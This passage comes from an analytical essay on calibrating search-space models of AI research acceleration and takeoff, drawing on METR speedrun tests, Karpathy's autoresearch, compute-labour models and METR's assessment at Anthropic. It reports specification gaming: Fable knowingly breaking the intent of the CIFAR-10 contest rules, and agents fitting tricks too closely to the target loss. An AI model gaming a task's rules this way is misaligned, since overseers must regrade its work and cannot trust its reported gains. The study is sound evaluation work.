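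The evidence for a plateau is weaker. Only Muse Spark 1.1 nearly stopped improving. Fable 5 made half of its progress on the first day and the other half over the following week, which fits two different curves. If the apple equation is right and Fable 5 found half of the remaining reachable improvements each day, it should have been almost finished by day five. If it gained a constant amount with every doubling of time, it would still have been improving at the end and would have improved further in a longer run. The timing of its later records could show which curve fits better.

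Memory could also produce fast early gains. The agents started well behind the human record, so a model trained after some of the later human improvements appeared might recall them. METR saw this in its own tests on the main track. When agents started from a record set in November 2024, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements and named one from a later record. METR did not count those runs as evidence.

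Starting at the frontier reduces this problem. In an earlier experiment, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents spent two weeks in the spring on the optimizer track and did about 10,000 training runs. Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, beating the human record at the time of 2,990. By the later comparison, the human record had fallen by another 390 steps, lower than any agent reached in either experiment. This fits the pattern of agents taking an early lead and humans then overtaking them, although the human contestants may have borrowed from the agents or worked with AI themselves.

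### Gains that disappear on checking

METR tested six models on the main track in mid-2026, with up to $10,000 per run. The agents started from the record of 85.56 seconds set in March, and no model showed signs of having memorized a way to beat it. Each agent had four machines with eight H100 chips apiece and could run experiments in parallel for up to five days.

After METR's checks, the gains stood at about 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and about 1% for GPT-5.5. At $2,500 per 1%, human contributors would have gained about 4% for $10,000. METR's expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human would make the same progress, was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the cost of human work, which is uncertain. If 1% costs $1,000, the horizons drop to $120 and $160, and if it costs $10,000, they rise to $14,400 and $9,400.

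The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, were noise and vanished when METR repeated the measurements. Training time and loss vary a little from run to run, so an agent that tries many variants and keeps the best score will tend to keep a lucky one. If the variation is 0.3% and an agent tries 650 variants, none of them really faster, then by the rule for the best of K draws the luckiest will look about 0.9% faster. Averaging eight runs of every variant reduces this false gain to about 0.3%, and averaging forty reduces it to 0.14%. GPT-5.5 did produce about 650 variants, and METR repeated every promising solution at least 40 times.

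Other gains were real but brittle. Opus 4.8 removed the fixed end of training and stopped the run as soon as the loss reached the target of 3.28. GPT-5.5 froze part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. Both tricks save time at exactly that loss, and the speedrun's maintainer would have rejected both as fitted too closely to it.

The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the changes, and these accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's redesign of how the processors load data, worth 0.4%, which the agent found by studying the timings in its own logs. The maintainer described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs", and it was less likely to help with other models. A takeoff model that counts every improvement in an agent's log would therefore overstate progress, both because of noise and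 because some real gains don't carry over to other models.

Newer models can find more improvements, but people still need to check their work. The post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test on the CIFAR-10 speedrun, a contest to train an image classifier quickly, with a budget of 100 million tokens. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the best solution, while Fable cut the time by 7.6%, from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds, by shrinking images during training. Fable also broke the intent of the rules, sometimes knowingly, so people had to regrade its work to separate the real speed-up from the rest.

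### Seven hundred attempts

Most contest records leave out failed attempts. Autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a partial exception. In March 2026 Karpathy let an agent modify the training code of nanochat, a small language model, and test each change with about five minutes of training on one chip. Cunningham and Shetty report that the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%.

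About 3% of the changes worked, with an average gain of 0.6% each. According to Karpathy, the gains were real and added up, and he had missed them when tuning the code by hand. Most of the successful changes adjusted constants. Some changed the random seed, which sets the starting point of the random numbers in training, and a gain from a new seed is hard to distinguish from luck.

Autoresearch gained far more than METR's agents did, with less money and simpler experiments. The starting point probably explains much of the difference. Dozens of people and a few agents had already worked on the speedrun code that METR's agents started from, so fewer easy gains remained. A success rate measured on one program therefore may not apply to another.

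By April 2026 the speedrun's official history credited four records to AI agents working with people. According to Brunborg's list, they cut the record time by 1.2%, 0.9%, 0.5% and 1.3%, about as much as a typical human record. METR rated the ideas behind these records as shallow to moderate, but noted that a random sample of recent human records would look much the same. One of the agents, Station, found that the code had been ignoring a setting for months, which no human contestant had noticed.

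### Limited reach or a poor setup

An agent that stops improving may have run out of ideas it is capable of finding. It may also have a poor setup, with too few experiments, wasteful ones, or instructions that limit it to one approach. A takeoff model has to treat these cases differently because a poor setup can be fixed in an afternoon, while an agent that has run out of ideas needs a better AI model to make further progress.

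METR considers its setup inefficient because experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. It argues that a cheaper setup would shift the curves left without raising the level at which they flatten. That is plausible if agents already try everything they can think of, but the runs didn't test it.

One way to test whether a result is the best a model can do is to keep the model and change the software around it. Prime Intellect ran Kimi K3 with two different programs. With one it reached 2,974 steps in 5.1 days, and with the other it reached 2,930 in 3.6 days, using about a sixth as many tokens. The first result was therefore not the best the model could do. The comparison is rough because these are the best of several runs and the conditions may have differed in other ways.

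The reverse test keeps the setup the same and changes the model. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Fable found a technique that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 missed with the same number of tokens, which suggests that the models differ in which techniques they can find.

Researchers could learn more by starting a fresh copy of the same model where the last one stopped. If the new copy soon makes progress, the first was probably stuck in its own line of thought. If it finds nothing after many attempts, further progress is more likely to be beyond the model's reach. Researchers could also give the agent a hint from the next human record to see whether it can carry out an idea it never proposed. Proposing an idea and getting it to work are different abilities, so a simulated searcher should have a separate setting for each.

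### No acceleration by August

If agents were finding many improvements, progress in public contests should have sped up. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for a speedup in seven series: NanoGPT, CIFAR-10, file compression, two measures of mathematical optimization software, the chess program Stockfish, and the matrix multiplication exponent. None showed a clear acceleration. Stockfish, for example, was still gaining about 50 rating points a year, as it had since 2013.

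Reports of software vulnerabilities, by contrast, had risen sharply. The OpenSSL project, which maintains a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. METR lists several possible reasons for the difference, including how much people spend on AI in each field, how well suited the problems are to AI, and how much companies keep secret.

Two of the seven series jumped within three months of a careful finding of no acceleration. By the end of October, an AI-generated proof had lowered the matrix multiplication exponent to 9/4, and Brunborg had broken the NanoGPT record. Although only the first advance was clearly AI's doing, both show that a steady trend in a single series is poor evidence that there are no sudden jumps ahead.

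### What the records leave out

Public records also miss work inside AI companies. METR notes that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve sped up one part of Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Companies probably make other such gains without announcing them. Anthropic also built limits into Fable 5 on requests aimed at developing leading language models, so tests of the public version may understate what the company's own researchers can do with it.

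Borrowed ideas make progress look easier than it is. METR estimates that contestants spent about 2 hours per 1% gain on imported ideas and about eight times as long on invented ones, because the contest doesn't count the hours that other researchers spent on a paper or a library. A takeoff model that used the lower figure would be assuming that the outside world keeps supplying ideas. If AI systems did all the research themselves, they would also have to do the work that the contest leaves out.

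Finally, the speedrun's network has 124 million parameters, and the largest models trained with Muon have about 8,000 times as many. Muon's gain carried over to that scale, but other gains may not. A table of common phrases helps a network that has trained for only seconds. A model trained on trillions of words has already learned most of those phrases, so the table would probably help it less, though large models also do poorly on text that appeared only once or twice in their training data. Contestants have no reason to check whether their gains carry over, since the contest rewards speed at a single small scale.

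## What data would calibrate a search-space model

Calibrating a model means setting its assumptions from measurements and then checking its predictions on data that played no part in setting them. The existing records are too thin for this, mainly because they leave out most failures. A search-space model needs at least six measured quantities:

| Quantity | Data needed | Who could hold them | Main bias |
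|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeed | Every change tried, with its result | AI companies, and anyone who runs research agents | People discard weak ideas before testing them |
| Sizes of the successes | Repeated measurements of every accepted change | Contest maintainers, AI companies | Luck inflates small gains, and large ones are too rare to count |
| How gains combine | Tests of changes alone, in pairs and all together | University groups, at small scale | Researchers tuned later changes to fit earlier ones |
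| Transfer to larger scale | The same change at several training budgets | Companies with large clusters | Only changes that helped at small scale get a large test |
| Effect of a better searcher | Agents of different strength working on the same code | AI companies, outside evaluators | Newer models may remember published answers |
| Cost of experiments | Compute, labour and waiting time, including failures | AI companies | Borrowed papers and software look free |

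Even the first quantity, the success rate, depends on what counts as an attempt. If an engineer thinks of 50 ideas, codes 10, runs 3 and keeps 1, the success rate is 2% of ideas, 10% of coded ideas or 33% of runs. Any of these will do if the model's feedback rule counts attempts the same way. But a modeller who takes the 33% from a log of completed runs and multiplies it by the number of ideas an AI system can produce will overstate progress about 17-fold.

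### Eighty gains and two tails

The sizes of the successes raise a statistical problem that better record-keeping can't remove. Suppose a contest has 80 accepted improvements, each of which raises speed by at least 0.5%, because noise hides anything smaller. Two modellers propose different distributions for them:

- **Power law.** Gains follow a Pareto distribution that starts at 0.5% and has a tail index of 1.5.
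- **Lognormal.** Gains have a median of 0.14% and a spread s of 1.27, so only the largest 16% reach 0.5% and enter the record.

Among recorded gains, the two distributions have the same average on a log scale. They predict these numbers of gains in a sample of 80:

| Gain of at least | Power law | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28 | 31 |
| 2% | 10 | 9 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.0009 |

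The power law and the lognormal are almost the same for gains of up to 2%, which make up about 70 of the 80 gains. At 50%, the power law predicts 86 times as many gains as the lognormal. A single gain of that size would be strong evidence for the power law, but 92% of samples drawn from the power law don't contain one.

Suppose a statistician knows both curves exactly and picks the one that makes the 80 gains more probable. By an approximate calculation, the statistician will pick the wrong curve about a quarter of the time if the gains follow the power law, and nearly a fifth of the time if they follow the lognormal. Reducing both error rates to 5% would take about 350 gains.

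In practice, modellers have to estimate the curves from the same data, which is harder. A test that wrongly rejects a true power law 5% of the time would detect this lognormal in only about half of samples. If the true distribution is a power law, no test can rule out every lognormal, however many gains are observed, because a lognormal with a low enough median and a wide enough spread will fit the gains above the cutoff about as well.

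Estimating the tail index from the largest gains doesn't help much either. If the searcher draws programs independently, the gains have the same tail index as the space, but with ten observations the standard error is about a third of the estimate. An estimate of 1.5 is then compatible with anything from about 0.6 to 2.4, which includes the threshold of 2 for a runaway under the squaring rule.

The choice between the power law and the lognormal hardly matters for some forecasts. Another 80 gains would multiply speed by about 3.0 on average under the power law and 2.6 under the lognormal, and luck alone could produce a gap of that size. But the chance that the next 80 include a gain of 50% or more is 8% under the power law and 0.1% under the lognormal. A modeller with enough data to forecast the average pace can therefore still have far too little to forecast a jump.

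More attempts would help, and they are feasible on a small program. If 3% of attempts succeed, roughly the rate in Karpathy's experiment with nanochat, 350 gains take about 12,000 attempts. At five minutes each on one chip, that is about 1,000 chip-hours. Nobody could do that many full-size training runs of a leading language model. Under the power law, a gain of 50% or more would still turn up only about once in 33,000 attempts. Pooling data from several contests is a poor substitute, because a mixture of lognormals with different spreads has a heavier tail than a single lognormal with a typical spread. The pooled data could therefore look like a power law even if none of the contests follows one.

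### Logging attempts and restarting agents

AI agents make the missing failures much easier to collect, because the software that runs them can save every proposal. A useful log would record the code before and after each change, the gain the agent expected, the compute used and the measured result. It would also include ideas the agent considered and dropped. Retesting a random sample of rejected changes would show how many good ones the agent threw away because of an unlucky measurement.

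A log from one agent isn't enough to separate the agent's skill from how common good ideas are in the search space. If the success rate stays at 3% for a year, good ideas may be as common as before, or they may have become rarer while the agent improved. Restarting agents of different strength from the same old version of the code would measure the effect of skill, and restarting one agent from several versions would measure how the supply of good ideas changes. An experiment with three agents and four versions, with each combination repeated several times, would measure both effects.

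These comparisons need more attempts than most published tests have. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a stronger agent succeeds 6% of the time when a weaker one succeeds 3% of the time, researchers need about 750 attempts by each agent, about as many as Karpathy's agent made. To detect a rise from 3% to 4.5%, they need about 2,500 each. Both figures assume that attempts are independent, so researchers need more if an agent keeps proposing similar changes.

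The main threat to the design, as in the speedrun tests, is that models may remember published improvements. Researchers could use private code, or compare only models trained before the later improvements became public. However, private code may still resemble public code, and the second option leaves out the newest models.

### How gains combine, and what biologists do

Biologists have the same problem with proteins, and much better data. Each position in a protein can hold any of 20 amino acids, so four positions allow 160,000 variants, few enough for one experiment to measure nearly all of them, including the useless ones. Biologists often begin with a model in which each mutation adds a fixed amount to a hidden trait, such as the protein's stability, and a curve converts that trait into fitness. They then add terms for pairs of mutations that affect each other. They test the model on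 variants they didn't use to fit it, for example by fitting it to single and double mutants and predicting the triple mutants. The prediction error that remains after allowing for measurement error is a measure of ruggedness.

The same approach would work for a small set of algorithmic changes. Ten changes make 1,024 possible programs, but it takes only 56 tests to cover the original program, the ten single changes and the 45 pairs. If a model fitted to those 56 results predicts the performance of the program with all ten changes, a landscape with only pairwise interactions may be good enough. If it fails, as multiplying separate gains failed for Gundlach and colleagues' Transformer, the modeller needs a more rugged landscape. This method measures how known improvements interact, but it doesn't estimate how many others remain.

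### The same change at several scales

Researchers can rerun accepted changes at several training budgets to test whether the gains hold in larger systems. They should also rerun some rejected changes, since a few may help only at large scale.

Extrapolation magnifies measurement errors. Suppose researchers measure a gain at two budgets a hundredfold apart, draw a straight line through the results on a log scale of compute, and extend it to a budget 10,000 times the larger one. The error in the prediction is 3.6 times the error in each measurement. If each measurement is accurate to half a percentage point, the prediction is accurate to about 1.8 points, which is too imprecise to be useful for a gain of 1%. Averaging repeated runs reduces this error but not the risk that the real trend departs from a straight line.

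*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports research suggesting that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. If that holds generally, low-compute experiments will miss the improvements that matter most for a forecast. A calibrated model would then need a joint distribution of gain and the compute required for testing, because drawing the two independently would produce too many large improvements that take little compute to test.

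### Separating effort from compute

A takeoff model also has to account for what happens when AI systems supply far more research labour while the amount of hardware stays the same. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to work this out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted an equation in which compute and labour can be either substitutes, so that more of one can make up for less of the other, or complements, so that the scarcer one limits progress.

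The two are substitutes in the baseline version but complements in a second version, which accounts for how large the leading models have become. The second version makes this adjustment because a company with ten times the compute can run no more full-size experiments than before if training each model also takes ten times as much compute. Both versions use the same companies and years, so their opposite implications for an intelligence explosion come from how they count compute.

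A simple version of the equation shows why company records can't settle this. Let K be compute and L be labour, both starting at 1, and let research effort be

(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Positive values of ρ make the two inputs substitutes, and negative values make them complements. If K stays at 1, research effort grows as follows:

| Labour multiplied by | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
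| 2 | 1.46 | 1.40 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| No limit | no limit | 32 | 2 |

Doubling labour barely distinguishes the three cases, but multiplying it by a hundred separates them clearly. Companies have never done anything like that with people. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, OpenAI's compute has recently grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Compute per employee has therefore grown only about 1.6-fold a year, and the test needs labour to grow faster than compute.

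The maximum speed-up from adding labour depends heavily on ρ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the example of ρ = −0.2, where unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold. With equal weights, as in the table, changing ρ to −0.1 raises that limit to about 1,000, and changing it to −0.4 lowers it to about 6. Forethought quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of how strongly compute and labour complement each other.

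Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how many innovations they find. AI agents make the experiment easier to extend, because an organiser can assign 1, 10 or 100 copies to the same starting code and give each group a small or large compute budget. If 100 copies on the small budget find hardly more innovations than 10 copies do, either compute is limiting them or they are all having the same ideas. Repeating the test with a mixture of models would help distinguish these two explanations.

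Ho and Whitfill also want experiments on how much software progress comes from better data, a question Patel and Han have since begun to answer. Ho and Whitfill want to test whether algorithms found in small training runs work in large ones too, but they warn that testing an innovation at the largest scale takes as much compute as a leading company's training run. Few organisations have that much, and most of those that do compete with one another.

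### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

One such company, Anthropic, let outsiders examine its records. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

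The main public evidence is a benchmark index on which Anthropic's recent progress is 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also reports that other reasonable analysis choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

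METR saw much of what a search-space model needs. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes its summary, which lists:

- past improvements in algorithmic efficiency, data efficiency and the use of hardware;
- headcount, and which staff members deserve credit for which progress;
- training compute, and spending on running AI agents;
- internal documents about research that AI did autonomously.

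The summary mentions no log of failed experiments and no tests of how gains combine. Such records may exist, since Anthropic redacted the detailed description.

It also redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's list of what it could not discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but outsiders can't check this finding without the redacted evidence. METR itself is not confident in the finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

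Outsiders also can't tell what kind of search produced the doubling. Suppose a company used to make 1,000 attempts a month, of which 3% succeeded with an average gain of 1%. It could double its pace by making 2,000 attempts at the same success rate, or by making 1,000 attempts at a success rate of 6%. The benchmark index would look the same either way. But the first method stops working when the company runs out of compute for experiments, while the second needs no extra compute.

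Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster and increase the risks that worry METR. That is a serious reason to withhold descriptions of methods, but it applies less to a list of gain sizes without their causes. METR, or another evaluator with similar access, could also fit the distributions at Anthropic and publish only the estimates and their errors.

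Short public summaries can hide uncertainty as well as methods. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration from AI below a factor of 2, so a modeller who fitted a curve to that statement would have treated 2 as an upper limit. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, described a higher true figure as plausible, and included an indicator from which METR calculated 1.97. In its review of the report's section on automated research, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

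### Would aggregate returns be enough?

An economist might reply that this detail is unnecessary, because total effort and total progress are enough to estimate r, the returns to research. A model with six uncertain quantities can also fit almost any record, and it can be wrong in more ways than a model with one.

The single number is hard to estimate, though. Ho and Whitfill estimate it for language models by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency (1.1 a year, in natural logarithms) by the growth rate of research inputs. They guess that compute makes up two thirds of those inputs, which gives returns of about 0.96. For the case where hardware stops growing and only labour feeds back, they use a standard equation that divides the returns by three, leaving about 0.32. Their other method, which measures effort by counting published papers, gives a central estimate above 1 before the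 same correction. Counting papers leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. Counting only a company's own staff and compute leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise the estimated returns.

Erdil and colleagues say that a measure of research effort should at least explain progress better than a model in which effort has no effect. They find that often no available measure does. They also recall that Nicholas Bloom and other economists wanted to study the falling price of light but gave up because they could not construct a record of research covering everything from electric generators to LEDs.

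A model of aggregate returns may still be the better choice for forecasting average progress over the next year or two, since it has fewer parameters to get wrong. It is much less useful for predicting jumps or what happens when a new kind of searcher takes over. A fair test is to compare its predictions with the landscape model's on records that weren't used to fit either one. The landscape model's extra detail is justified only if it predicts better.

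### Sampling a space that only future systems can reach

A more basic objection is that the improvements that matter most for takeoff may be ones no present researcher or AI system would propose. If so, logging millions of attempts by current agents would measure the wrong part of the space. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* similarly acknowledges that nobody can yet measure its most important unknown, and it finds no historical analogue for it.

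Researchers could partly test a search-space model on past generations of AI. They could fit the model to the results of three older systems, predict what a fourth would find from the same starting code, and then run the fourth. Repeating this over several generations would show how quickly the predictions go wrong. If they are usually good for one generation and poor for two, the data give little support to a takeoff forecast that spans five. The test can't detect a change unlike any in earlier generations.

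Mathematical proofs can sometimes provide more information than sampling. A proven lower bound, like the one on the exponent of matrix multiplication, applies to every searcher, however capable. Few parts of AI research have such bounds, and the known ones are seldom enough to predict how fast a searcher will approach them.

A reader of Ho and Whitfill's article doubted that their experiments were the right approach and suggested studying the searcher instead, by asking what stops AI from automating real research, such as poor generalization or the need for too much data, and how quickly those barriers are falling. The answers would help predict when a better searcher will arrive but not how much it would find, so this approach would complement the experiments rather than replace them.

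### A procedure

With present data, no single landscape deserves to be called the calibrated one. A modeller can still find out which conclusions depend on the choice:

1. **Choose several landscapes.** They should differ on points that existing data can't settle, such as whether the tail is lognormal or a power law, whether gains depend on compute, and whether a better searcher reaches new regions. Add two models with no landscape, one with constant growth and one with a smooth trend and random jumps. Erdil and colleagues describe models of the second kind, prompted partly by the sudden gain in the chess program Stockfish when it adopted neural networks in 2020.
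2. **Fix the questions in advance.** These might be the total speed-up over the next 80 gains, the chance of a gain above 50%, and the amount of compute used.
3. **Fit every model to the early records.** Use failures wherever a log exists, and keep all parameter values that fit about as well as the best ones.
4. **Predict the later records and score the probabilities.** Under a logarithmic score, a model that gave 8% to a large jump loses only about 0.08 more than one that gave 0.1% if no jump happens. If the jump does happen, the second model loses about 4.4 more than the first. One quiet period is therefore weak evidence for a thin tail.
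5. **Test the surviving models on another task.** A model tuned to image classifiers should predict something about language models without a complete refit.
6. **Publish the range of forecasts for each question.** In the example with 80 gains, the two tails give speed-ups of 2.6 and 3.0, close enough to report as roughly threefold. Their chances of a large jump are 0.1% and 8%, and an average of 4% would hide the disagreement.
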